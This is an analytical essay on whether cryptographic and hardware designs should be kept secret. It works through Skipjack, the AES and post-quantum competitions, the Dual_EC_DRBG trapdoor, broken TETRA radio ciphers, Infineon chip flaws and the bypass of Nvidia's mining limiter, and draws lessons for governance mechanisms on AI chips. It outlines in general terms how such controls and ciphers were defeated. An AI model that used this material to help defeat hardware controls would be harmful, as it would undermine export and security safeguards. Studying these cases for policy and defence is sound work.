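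Skipjack scrambles a message in 32 rounds. The researchers found a difference between two inputs that can never produce a certain difference 24 rounds later. If a guessed key implies that this happened, the guess must be wrong. Eliminating keys this way let them attack 31 of the 32 rounds in about 2⁷⁸ steps, only four times faster than the 2⁸⁰ steps needed to try every key. The attack requires billions of chosen messages and more than two million terabytes of memory, and it does not extend to the full cipher.

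The NSA's secret design was therefore good. The head of its evaluation team had told the 1993 reviewers that only brute force would break Skipjack, and the public attacks on the full cipher did not prove him wrong. But Skipjack's safety margin was thin. When the same researchers removed three of its 320 XOR operations, a basic way of combining bits, they could break all 32 rounds on a personal computer in seconds. Schneier called the design sound but "very fragile". The NSA may have known exactly how much strength it needed and added no more. Outsiders could not have judged whether the strength was sufficient, or even known how small the margin was, while the design was classified.

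Skipjack's key length became inadequate sooner than the 36-year calculation suggested. In 1998 a purpose-built machine recovered a DES key in 56 hours, so a cipher only as costly to break as DES was no longer very secure. By 2015, NIST had stopped allowing Skipjack for encryption because its 80-bit keys were too short.

### Two open competitions

Clipper led NIST to choose its next cipher differently. Smid writes that a cipher designed, evaluated and proposed by the government alone would have struggled to win acceptance. NIST's cryptography group was also small and had no money for outside research. NIST therefore held a competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in which anyone could submit a cipher or attack the submissions. Every entry had to be public and free to use worldwide. According to Nextgov's *NIST names finalists in AES development* (1999), the 15 candidates came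 from 12 countries.

In 2016, NIST began a similar process to find replacements for the public-key methods that a large quantum computer could break. It received 82 submissions and accepted 69 as complete. The AES dates below come from NIST's *AES Development*.

| | AES | Post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Formal call | September 1997 | December 2016 |
| First round | 15 candidates | 69 candidates |
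| Later rounds | 5 finalists (1999) | 26 candidates (2019), then 15 (2020) |
| Selection | Rijndael (October 2000) | 4 schemes (July 2022), with a fifth in March 2025 |
| First standard | November 2001 | August 2024 |
| From call to standard | About 4 years | Nearly 8 years |

A competition gives people a reason to do the dull checking that the volunteers Anderson describes tend to avoid. Entrants can improve their chances by breaking rival designs, and academics can build a reputation by breaking any of the entries. At the first AES conference, other cryptographers found weaknesses in Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, almost as soon as its designers had presented it.

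Two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, designed the winner, Rijndael. By 2020 NIST had validated more than 5,700 implementations of AES. AES did much better than Clipper partly because it could run in cheap software and had no built-in government access. Openness also helped, since foreign buyers could examine the cipher, which they could not do with Skipjack.

The post-quantum competition also showed how long public review can miss a fatal flaw. SIKE was a method for two parties to agree on a key, based on relationships between elliptic curves, and its keys were unusually small. Its core idea dated from 2011, and it entered the competition in 2017. In July 2022 NIST moved it into a fourth round for further study. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack that recovered a key at SIKE's lowest security level in about an hour on a single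 processor core, and at its highest level in about 21 hours. Their main tool was a theorem in pure mathematics that Ernst Kani had published in 1997.

Earlier in 2022, before SIKE was broken, Ward Beullens, then at IBM, had broken the lowest security level of Rainbow in a weekend on a laptop. Rainbow, a signature scheme, had reached the final group of candidates.

Two academics found the attack on SIKE without needing anyone's permission, before NIST had standardised the scheme. A small invited panel would have needed the right mathematicians to find it. Even so, publication took 11 years to expose the flaw, and a government could have found it earlier and said nothing. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on live web traffic in 2019, but combined it with a conventional key exchange, so an attacker would have had to break both. A chipmaker that had relied on SIKE alone and built it into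 circuitry would have had no such protection and no way to patch it.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the origin of constants

People can check a published design only if they can also check where its constants came from. Dual_EC_DRBG was one of four random number generators that NIST standardised in 2006. Such generators supply the secret keys for other cryptography, so an eavesdropper who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys without breaking any cipher.

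The generator used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, whose coordinates NIST published. Multiplying a point by a secret number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is infeasible. The generator kept a secret number, *s*. To produce output, it calculated *sQ* and released most of the bits of that point's x-coordinate. It then calculated *sP* and used that point's x-coordinate as the next *s*.

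This is safe if nobody knows how *P* and *Q* are related. But suppose that whoever chose them knows a number *e* such that *P* = *eQ*. From a piece of output, that person can reconstruct the point *sQ* and multiply it by *e*:

*e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*

The result reveals the generator's next secret number, and so all its later output. The generator omitted 16 bits of each output, which left an attacker at most 65,536 possibilities to try, the same number as in the attack on Clipper's checksum.

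Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, presented this problem at a cryptography conference in August 2007. Some value of *e* had to exist for any choice of points, but nobody could tell from the standard whether someone knew it. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone of planting a trapdoor. The NSA had supplied the points without showing how it chose them. One of the standard's drafters told a NIST colleague in a 2004 email, later made public, that the NSA had rejected generating *Q* in a way that others could verify. The standard let users generate their own points, but a product had to use the supplied points to get government certification.

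Cryptographers had other reasons to avoid the generator. It was far slower than the alternatives, and its output was slightly biased. Even so, the security company RSA made it the default in a widely used software library. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that included this default setting. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG in September 2013, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. NIST removed the generator from its recommendations in April 2014, nearly seven years after the warning. Publication had let outsiders find the danger but did not make NIST or RSA act on their findings.

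An outsider can also take over a trapdoor. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed that it had found unauthorised code in its firewall software. Outside researchers established that the firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG with Juniper's own choice of the constant *Q*, and that an intruder had replaced that *Q* in 2012 while changing little else. Anyone who knew the number linking the new *Q* to *P* could have decrypted traffic that the firewalls were supposed to protect.

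The usual safeguard is to derive constants by a published procedure that leaves the designer little freedom, such as hashing a simple phrase or taking the digits of π, so that anyone can repeat the calculation. An AI chip needs a further safeguard for the public keys stored in it. Its RTL might include the public key that checks licences, but it would not show how many people hold the matching private key. The manufacturer would have to document how it generated the key pair, preferably in front of witnesses, and who has had access to the private key since.

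### Why intelligence agencies still keep ciphers secret

Unexplained constants in a cipher can be benign. When IBM designed DES in the 1970s, with advice from the NSA, it did not explain how it chose the cipher's substitution tables, and many outsiders suspected a trapdoor. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis and found that the tables resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed in 1994 that the team knew about the technique in 1974. They had kept quiet because explaining the tables would have revealed a powerful method for attacking other ciphers.

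The best argument for keeping some ciphers secret is that an agency that both makes and breaks codes may lose more by teaching rivals its methods than it gains from their criticism. When the Defense Department released Skipjack, it said the decision did not apply to other classified NSA algorithms. The NSA still keeps a set of secret ciphers, Suite A, for some especially sensitive communications.

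The NSA also needs outside reviewers less than most designers do. The 1993 report on Skipjack describes dozens of NSA evaluators whose job was to break the cipher, many of whom spent at least a year on it. Suppose 30 of them worked 1,800 hours each, and secrecy made flaws five times harder to find. By the break-even formula from Anderson's model, publication would have had to attract an extra 216,000 hours of honest outside work, or about 120 person-years. The model fits a single cipher only loosely, but it shows why a large team can reasonably doubt that outsiders would add enough work to justify publication.

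The agency also benefits from designing equipment for its own side, controlling who receives it and being able to order users to replace it. The enemy has to capture a device before studying it, so secrecy adds an obstacle around a cipher that the agency has already designed to survive exposure. Even so, since 2003 the US government has allowed AES, a public cipher, to protect top secret material, provided that the NSA reviews the equipment.

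In-house review is much less useful for convincing anyone else. In 2013 the NSA published the full designs of two ciphers for small devices, Simon and Speck, and then sought international standards for them. Delegates from several countries, including US allies, resisted, and some cited Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA dropped the smallest versions in 2017, but the International Organization for Standardization still rejected the rest for its main standard on lightweight ciphers in 2018, although nobody had broken either cipher.

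## Closed designs that held for years: TETRA radios and certified security chips

In 1995, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standardised TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio), which became the most widely used police radio system outside the United States. ETSI published most of the standard but kept the ciphers secret. Police, soldiers and ambulance crews in more than 100 countries talk over TETRA, and operators of pipelines, railways and power grids use it to send commands to remote equipment.

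TETRA had four ciphers for radio traffic, all with 80-bit keys. ETSI intended TEA2 for European emergency services and TEA3 for emergency services elsewhere. TEA1 and TEA4 were for general use, though hardly anyone adopted TEA4. Some police and military forces outside Europe also used TEA1. Only manufacturers that ETSI accepted as "bona fide" could see the ciphers. They had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and protect the ciphers in their radios against reverse engineering.

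### What it took to recover the ciphers

Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) described how they got past that protection in *All cops are broadcasting*. The three work at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security consultancy, and had a grant from a non-profit foundation. They bought their radio on eBay, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*. They chose a Motorola model that stored the ciphers as encrypted software, because ciphers built into circuitry would have taken much more time and money to extract.

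The radio ran the ciphers inside a trusted execution environment. The researchers used a software flaw to run their own code on the radio, then measured differences in how long its processor took to decrypt data. These differences revealed the keys that protected the cipher software. The researchers recovered TEA1, TEA2, TEA3 and the algorithms that radios and base stations use to authenticate each other.

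Midnight Blue says it started the project in January 2021 and first had contact with the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre that December. If all three researchers had worked on it full-time at $200,000 a year each, the work up to then would have cost less than $600,000, or less than 60 cents a radio for an attacker interested in a million radios. Reverse-engineering an AI chip would cost more if its secrets were in circuitry, as the choice of radio suggests, but might not if they were in firmware.

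Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had already obtained TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source and noticed the same weakness in TEA1, but did not intend to publish it. Midnight Blue's *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023), a set of conference slides, points out that many manufacturers in different countries had the specifications. The most capable adversaries had therefore probably obtained them too, from a local manufacturer or by theft. The non-disclosure agreements restricted academics more than spies, because academics wanted to publish and had to stay within the law.

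### An 80-bit key with 32 bits of strength

TEA1 accepts an 80-bit key, but its first step compresses the key to 32 bits, and everything afterwards depends only on those 32. An eavesdropper therefore has 2³² keys to try, or about 4.3 billion, instead of 2⁸⁰. Meijer and colleagues' program could try them all in 52 seconds on one graphics card. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would take

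52 seconds × 2⁴⁸ ≈ 460 million years.

The attack needs only a receiver and a computer, works on old recordings and leaves no trace. Someone who has found the 32 bits can also encrypt forged messages. With a few more minutes of computing, the researchers could recover the full 80-bit key, which works across the whole network rather than on a single channel.

The reduction in TEA1 was deliberate. A developer of the cipher told Crypto Museum that it was mandatory for export approval and clearly visible in the code of the specification. In the journalist Kim Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, said that a group of cryptographers, some of them members of governments, had designed the cipher and that ETSI's own TETRA project learned of the reduction only when it received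 the cipher. An ETSI spokeswoman added that the radio manufacturers knew. Some foreign officials apparently knew too. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) noted that a leaked US diplomatic cable from 2006 about Italian TETRA radios for Iran described their encryption as "less than 40-bits".

TEA1 was in effect an export restriction hidden in the product. The US government had at least announced that Clipper gave it access, so customers could refuse to buy the chip. A railway that bought TEA1 radios believed it was getting 80-bit encryption and had no reason to add a second layer.

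Murgatroyd thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier, reasoning that computing power doubles every 18 months. The graphics card in the experiment went on sale in 2016, 14 doublings after 1995. At that rate, a comparable processor in 1995 would have needed 16,384 times as long, or about ten days. That might have stopped a burglar with a scanner, but not a government, which could have used many processors at once. Midnight Blue responded by running the attack on a 1998 consumer laptop.

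### ETSI's defence and its change of mind

ETSI (2023) responded in July that export rules determined the strength of the encryption, that it did not consider this a "backdoor" and that it knew of no attacks on working networks. Export rules explain why TEA1 was weak, but not why buyers were left to think otherwise. When Zetter asked why ETSI had not disclosed the effective key length, Murgatroyd replied that the algorithms were private. On the lack of known attacks, Dark Reading's *TETRA Owner Dismiss Backdoor Claims in Vulnerability Research* quotes the reply that passive eavesdropping on TEA1 causes no interference for anyone to notice.

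Murgatroyd made a better point about the other flaws, which he said all lay in the protocol that ETSI had published. This is true of the most serious one. An attacker with a false base station can trick a radio into encrypting two messages with the same stream of bits, and so recover their contents whichever cipher the radio uses. Meijer and colleagues agree that someone could have found this flaw without seeing the ciphers. Nobody had reported it in more than 25 years, so publishing a specification does not guarantee that anyone will study it. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secret ciphers discouraged researchers from studying the published protocol.

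But two of the other flaws involved secret algorithms. One lets an eavesdropper identify and track individual radios, which could warn criminals that they are under surveillance. The other lets an attacker posing as a base station set a radio's session key to zero if the radio's random numbers are predictable. The standard did not mention that its security depended on those numbers, and Meijer and colleagues could see this only after recovering the authentication algorithms.

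The ciphers that ETSI had not weakened fared better. Meijer and colleagues found no serious flaw in TEA2, but in TEA3 they found an odd substitution table that gives the same output for two different inputs. Murgatroyd said British government cryptographers had assured him it was harmless, without explaining why. Zetter pointed out that they would say so whether or not it was true. Gregor Leander, a cryptographer at Bochum, then examined the table and told Zetter that it was poorly done but his team could not see how to exploit it.

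Murgatroyd said that governments had strongly recommended secrecy. ETSI had also kept its three replacement ciphers, TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7, secret. When Zetter remarked that TETRA owed its reputation to obscurity, he answered that obscurity was "also a way of maintaining security". Within months the committee reversed its policy. ETSI (2023) announced in November that its members, including governments and manufacturers, had agreed by consensus to publish all the original and replacement ciphers. It cited AES and said that public scrutiny could uncover flaws before widespread deployment. ETSI's *TCCE Activity Report 2023* added that TEA2 and TEA3 should remain just as secure if they became public, which, if correct, means that secrecy had contributed little to their security.

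Publication soon allowed outsiders to examine more. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* describes TEA1 as apparently weakened on purpose, though it considers the word "backdoor" debatable. It also notes parallels in TEA4 and in TEA7, which ETSI had introduced only in 2022.

Nobody can strengthen TEA1 without making it incompatible with existing radios, and switching to another cipher means updating or replacing every device on a network. ETSI's remedy was end-to-end encryption, which adds a separate layer between the sender's radio and the receiver's. Midnight Blue then reverse-engineered one such product, made by the radio company Sepura. Bokslag (2025) reported that one variant reduces its 128-bit key to 56 bits, the length that had made DES breakable by 1998. An attacker could also insert voice traffic into encrypted channels and replay old text messages. Bokslag also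 planned to demonstrate forged commands to industrial equipment, an attack that had until then been theoretical.

Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* reported in August 2025 that an official fix for the false base station attack was also inadequate. It passed on advice that users check whether they had the 56-bit variant, which, once again, they could not have known from the advertised key length. iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms* reported that the researchers looked at only one product but thought others might have similar problems.

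Nobody knows how many people the secrecy harmed. Midnight Blue cites some indications that eavesdroppers have targeted TETRA systems but no hard evidence that anyone used these flaws. To limit the damage from disclosure, its researchers waited more than a year and a half before going public, although Dutch guidelines suggest six months for hardware. They also never released their attack code.

### Infineon's certified chips

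Independent evaluators missed two serious flaws in the cryptographic code of Infineon, a German company that makes security chips for identity cards, login tokens and computers. Infineon kept the code closed but submitted it to laboratories working under Common Criteria, the standard that gives credit for confidentiality.

Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues announced the first, known as ROCA, in October 2017. They found it without Infineon's code. Some of them had earlier compared tens of millions of RSA keys from different software libraries and smartcards and noticed that keys from Infineon chips looked unusual.

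An RSA public key is the product of two large secret prime numbers, and the key is safe only if nobody can work out the primes. Finding primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon used a shortcut. It generated candidates of the form

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M),

where M is the product of many small primes. This guarantees that none of those small primes divides p, which saves a lot of testing. But M is almost as large as p, and only k and a are random. In a 512-bit RSA key, each 256-bit prime had just 99 bits of randomness.

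An attacker needed only the public key, and could tell from it immediately whether a vulnerable chip had generated it. The researchers used 2017 prices to estimate the worst-case cost of breaking a single key.

| RSA key length | Computing time on one processor core | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $40 to $80 |
| 2,048 bits | 141 years | $20,000 to $40,000 |

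The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the real number might be 100 to 1,000 times higher. Estonia had issued some 750,000 affected identity cards, which people used to sign contracts and deal with the state. Breaking all of the cards' 2,048-bit keys would have cost at least $15 billion, but breaking one key to impersonate a particular minister or banker might have cost no more than $40,000. That November, Estonia suspended the cards' certificates until their owners updated them.

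The flaw had been in certified products since at least 2012. Infineon said evaluators had found no mathematical weakness in the method. A published formula would probably have attracted attention sooner, because a cryptographer could have seen how little of each prime was random.

The second flaw, EUCLEAK, went unnoticed for longer, through 14 years and about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations. Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, disclosed it in September 2024. Infineon's chips make many of their digital signatures with ECDSA, a method that uses a new secret number for each signature. The time taken by one step of the calculation depended on that number. Roche could recover the number, and then the private key, by recording the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

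He demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to online accounts. The attack required about €11,000 of equipment, considerable expertise, a few minutes of measurements with the casing open and about a day of computing. The flaw affected a wide range of Infineon security chips, though the total number is uncertain. Owners of YubiKeys with the older firmware could not update them and had to accept the risk or buy new ones.

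For most YubiKey owners the risk was small, because a thief had to take the device, open it and return it unnoticed. The owner of an AI chip with a similar flaw would already have the chip, so he could take his time copying its device key and then use the key to fake the chip's location. Giving every chip its own key would also offer less protection, because most of the work would go into developing the attack, and extracting the next key would take comparatively little.

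Secrecy probably did delay Roche somewhat. To understand Infineon's code, he first had to find a programmable smartcard that used the same library, so that he could study calculations with keys he already knew. Open code can also contain the same mistake. In 2017 academics reported a similar leak in OpenSSL, a widely used open-source library. But evaluators had failed dozens of times to notice or report Infineon's leak, even though checking for variable timing is standard.

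### What "not publicly broken" proves

Secrecy has a better record in tamper-responding enclosures. At level 4, the highest level of the US standard FIPS 140, a cryptographic device must detect an intrusion from any direction and erase its keys. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, counted four devices at that level, sold by IBM and Private Machines. The manufacturers disclose little about their tamper sensors, and nobody has publicly broken the devices. Petrie and Aarne suggest that obscurity is a common defence in hardware, and the reason for the limited disclosure, because attackers have more of an advantage there than in cryptography.

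Secrecy probably helps here, because an attacker loses a device with each failed intrusion, whereas Midnight Blue could try to break into its radio as many times as it liked.

Petrie and Aarne also mention that someone broke an older IBM coprocessor. The best-known case is the IBM 4758, which banks used to protect customers' PINs. According to Unmitigated Risk, it erased its keys if anyone opened the case, drilled through it or exposed it to extreme temperatures. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted its keys without touching the enclosure, by exploiting the banking software that IBM supplied for the device. The attack required an insider with one particular permission and about 20 minutes' access to the device, plus a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing. IBM corrected the software a few months later. The level 4 certificate had covered the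 hardware and its basic start-up code but not the banking software.

As far as the public knows, no one has broken the 4758's physical enclosure. This is the best evidence in the device's favour, but it is weaker evidence that secrecy works, because IBM's engineers had published papers on the device's architecture and its general approach to tampering.

The lack of a public break is more reassuring the more likely a successful attacker would have been to publish. Suppose a buyer initially thinks there is an even chance that an enclosure has a practical weakness. If academics would have found and published such a weakness 90 per cent of the time, their silence reduces the chance to 9 per cent. If they would have done so only 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because few can afford to destroy the devices, the chance is still 47 per cent. An attack that only a state could carry out would almost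 never become public, so silence should barely change the buyer's estimate of that risk.

The other closed products also went unbroken in public for a time.

| Product | Flaw present from | Public break | Years without a public break |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA1 | 1995 | 2023 | 28 |
| Infineon RSA keys (ROCA) | 2012 or earlier | 2017 | At least 5 |
| IBM 4758 banking software | 1998 | 2001 | 3 |
| Infineon ECDSA (EUCLEAK) | 2010 | 2024 | 14 |

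TEA1 was by far the easiest of these designs to break. It had the longest clean record because so few people could examine it and report what they found. The level 4 enclosures are much better engineered, but their record comes from unusually favourable conditions. Most sit in the data centres of banks and other companies that own them and want their keys to stay secret, whereas an AI chip's enclosure might have to resist attacks by its owner.

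## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, 2021–2022

In February 2021, Nvidia began selling a gaming GPU, the GeForce RTX 3060, that it had designed to slow down when the owner used it to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. This limit is the closest precedent for a governance mechanism on an AI chip, because its design was closed, Nvidia now leads the market in AI chips, and the people trying to defeat it owned the hardware. By May 2022, outsiders had restored full mining speed on most of the affected models.

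### The limit and the handshake

Ethereum miners earned money by repeatedly running a calculation called hashing with slightly different inputs. A graphics card's hash rate is the number of attempts it makes each second, so halving the rate roughly halves what the card earns. In early 2021, miners were buying so many gaming cards that gamers struggled to find any. In response, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the RTX 3060's driver, the software through which a computer controls the card, would detect specific attributes of Ethereum's algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50 per cent. ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* noted that the limit applied only to Ethereum's algorithm and similar ones, so miners could still produce other currencies at full speed.

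In the same announcement, Nvidia also introduced a line of cards to sell to professional miners, which had no display outputs and so were useless to gamers. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* reported that the best mining card reached 86 million hashes a second (MH/s) on 320 watts, while the RTX 3080 gaming card reached 98 MH/s on 224 watts. AnandTech thought the mining cards made financial sense only if they were very cheap.

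Owners can alter or replace the driver on their computers, but Nvidia said that the limit did not depend on the driver alone. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes Nvidia spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo describing a "secure handshake" between the driver, the silicon and the firmware that prevented anyone from removing the limiter. He did not explain how the handshake worked, but presumably each part checked that the others were genuine, much as in secure boot. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* reported that the company was confident before the launch that nobody would get past the limiter.

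### From half speed to full speed

| Date | Event | Ethereum speed on affected cards |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nvidia launches the RTX 3060 | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases a driver without the limit | 100% in some configurations |
| May 2021 | Nvidia extends the limit to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards | About 50% |
| August 2021 | Outside mining software partly defeats the limit | About 70% |
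| February 2022 | Thieves take Nvidia's internal files | No known change |
| May 2022 | The mining company NiceHash announces a full unlock | 100% on most models |
| Later in 2022 | NiceHash partly unlocks the last version | 90% on the remaining two models |

Nvidia itself caused the first failure by releasing a driver without the limit. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that the error came to light less than three weeks after the card went on sale. Del Rizzo told TechRadar, in *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*, that a driver for developers "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Owners only had to install the driver to remove the limit, and the handshake did not stop them because the driver was genuine. Nvidia withdrew it, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH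 Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* noted that other websites still offered copies.

Nvidia reinstated the limit with a new driver, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported. In May it began labelling new cards "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia is Nerfing New RTX 3080 and 3070 Cards*, the change did not affect cards people had already bought.

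TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) credits NiceHash with the partial unlock in August, while PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* credits a rival program, NBMiner. PC Gamer adds that until May 2022 miners could get full use of a card only by mining a second currency alongside Ethereum.

In February 2022 a group calling itself Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and took about a terabyte of data, including source code for drivers and firmware, according to TechPowerUp's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code* (2022). The group said it had a way to bypass the LHR limit and offered to sell it. It also threatened to sell or release a folder of hardware files unless Nvidia removed the limit from its cards, according to PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter*.

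The group then made a second demand, quoted in Computing's *Hackers warn Nvidia to open-source their GPU drivers or face data leak*, that Nvidia make all its drivers open source by that Friday. If Nvidia complied, the group would keep the "Verilog" secret, meaning the RTL, which engineers write in the Verilog language. Otherwise, it would publish the chip files too. ITPro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands* says the group's stated aim was to help gamers and miners. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked* (2022) described the theft as a national security matter because Western dominance in computing relied so heavily on Nvidia's technology.

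NiceHash announced its full unlock about ten weeks after the news of the theft. Testers measured 117 MH/s on an RTX 3080 Ti, about a third more than the 85–88 MH/s they got with the earlier partial unlock. Some owners of other models saw no improvement. The newest version of the limiter, used on the RTX 3050 and one type of RTX 3080, took a little longer to bypass. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported that NiceHash had unlocked 90 per cent of those cards' mining performance.

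The LHR cards introduced in May 2021 therefore remained partly limited for almost a year. Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022, so the limit lasted for about 12 of the 16 months in which it mattered. That would count as a partial success if the slower cards had deterred miners. Ridley's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs* reports NiceHash's claim that the limit "did not discourage miners at all". But NiceHash's business depended on miners, so it had an interest in saying so.

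### How much of this was secrecy's fault

Secrecy did not cause the mistake in March, and publishing the source code would not have prevented it. Outsiders might have spotted the missing limit, but only after the driver was public. Better release procedures would have helped more, such as requiring a second person to approve each release or signing development code with a separate key that cards on sale would reject.

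Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, warns that owners of AI chips could also exploit a single faulty firmware release indefinitely on chips they last updated before it came out. Roll-back protection usually uses a counter that can only go up and that sets the oldest firmware version the chip will run. It can block the faulty release, but only on chips whose owners install the corrected version, and a miner with a working copy of the March driver had no reason to update.

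The partial unlock in August is harder to classify. The limiter had to recognise Ethereum mining among all the programs an owner might run, and publishing its detection rule would probably have made mining easier to disguise. Secrecy had some value, but not for long, because a miner can see the hash rate drop and so learns something from each attempt. This makes the rule closer to Swire's pit than to his hidden camera. Outside reviewers might have told Nvidia that recognising a workload is a weak basis for a limit, but it is less clear that they could have suggested a fix, since gamers were paying for a processor that could run any program. Openness would mainly have given buyers a reason to doubt that the limiter was unhackable.

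Neither openness nor secrecy keeps intruders out of a company's network. But secrecy gave the thieves who broke into Nvidia something to bargain with, because a threat to release a design has no force if the company has already published it. Secrecy also meant one break-in could save every later attacker the work of reverse engineering, however many chips they wanted to unlock. An open design would still leave plenty to steal, such as signing keys and plans for future products. Petrie also considers an employee who plants a backdoor or creates a modified firmware version. If the company signs it, chips will accept it as a legitimate release.

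There is no public evidence that NiceHash used the files stolen in February for its full unlock in May, and miners had already recovered much of the lost speed six months before the theft. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* noted that NiceHash did not reveal its method, presumably to make it harder for Nvidia to respond. Secrecy was now protecting the attacker, because Nvidia would have had to reverse-engineer NiceHash's closed software to find the flaw in its own.

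### Gaming cards and data-centre chips

The limiter was much easier to attack than a serious governance mechanism would be. Nvidia sold the cards to the public, no enclosure stopped people from opening them, and no inspectors checked them afterwards. Miners who removed the limit did not risk losing an export licence. Data centres are easier to monitor, and CNAS recommends using governance mechanisms mainly on the specialised chips installed there.

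Nvidia also had less at stake than a government would. It still made money when a miner bought a gaming card, so it had limited reason to spend heavily on the lock. The penalty was also mild, because a miner could match one full-speed card with two running at half speed. Under the licensing scheme that cuts an unlicensed GPU to 1 per cent of its performance, it would take 100.

Petrie and Aarne propose safeguards that the limiter lacked. Outside parties could verify the system, and it would accept an update only if enough pre-specified stakeholders had authorised it. The authorisation rule might have stopped the March driver, because several organisations would have had to approve the same mistake.

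The attackers were also weaker than an intelligence service with a chip laboratory. NiceHash, a commercial mining platform, still beat the limiter on most models within 15 months, and a state would presumably have needed less time. But NiceHash did not face a strong enclosure or a separate key in each chip, so we can infer little from its success about how long a state would need to defeat a design with both.

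The distinction between consumer cards and controlled chips may not last. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* relays a forum user's unconfirmed claim that a gaming card Nvidia makes for China restricts AI work as well as mining and will not work alongside a second GPU.

### The comparison with digital rights management

Smith had called the mining limiter essentially a form of digital rights management (DRM), the technology that film, music and software companies use to control what customers do with their purchases. Like the limiter, DRM has to withstand attempts by the device's owner to bypass it. In April 2024, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) also compared the RAND and CNAS proposals for AI chips to DRM. He called on-chip governance "conceptually very similar" in its design, enforcement and implementation, since both rely on remote attestation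 and tamper detection.

Rohlf argued that a state could probably extract the firmware and search it for flaws, and that no amount of obfuscation would guarantee security. He also expected states to target the source code where engineers write it, as well as the engineers' own devices. CNAS had cited Apple's iPhone as evidence that such technology can work, and Rohlf agreed that the phone's security hardware has largely resisted attacks. But he thought anyone trying to defeat export controls would invest far more than people who want to unlock a phone.

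By his test, the cost of defeating a good mechanism should grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. A mechanism open to a class break, such as a programming error that lets attackers run any code, would fail. One with a separate key for each device might pass if extracting each key took custom equipment. The mining limiter failed badly, since NiceHash did the work once and miners only had to download a program.

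Rohlf's other condition is that the mechanism must cover all sufficiently powerful GPUs, because buyers will otherwise choose the ones without it. Nvidia's limit did not meet this condition, since it never applied to the RTX 3090, which AnandTech listed at 121 MH/s, the fastest card in its comparison.

The analogy with DRM is too pessimistic in one respect. Once someone has removed the protection from a film, anyone can copy it, so a single break can be enough. Computing power cannot be copied, so unlocking one AI chip gives someone the use of only that chip, and a rival that wants 100,000 has to obtain and unlock them all. A software exploit makes the unlocking cheap, but the chips must still be bought and smuggled.

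*The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, an opinion article from May 2024, raised a different objection based on DRM, which it argued had locked customers in to particular providers and concentrated markets, especially in entertainment. This objection applies even if nobody breaks the mechanism. Publishing the design would only partly answer it, because customers who could read the rules still could not change them.

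Nobody appears to have answered Rohlf directly. The closest to a reply is Petrie's paper on offline licensing, which came out the same month and does not mention him. Petrie argues that licensing would probably be simpler to build than the mining limiter, because the chip would only need to count clock cycles, the ticks that pace its operations, rather than distinguish one kind of work from another. His sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

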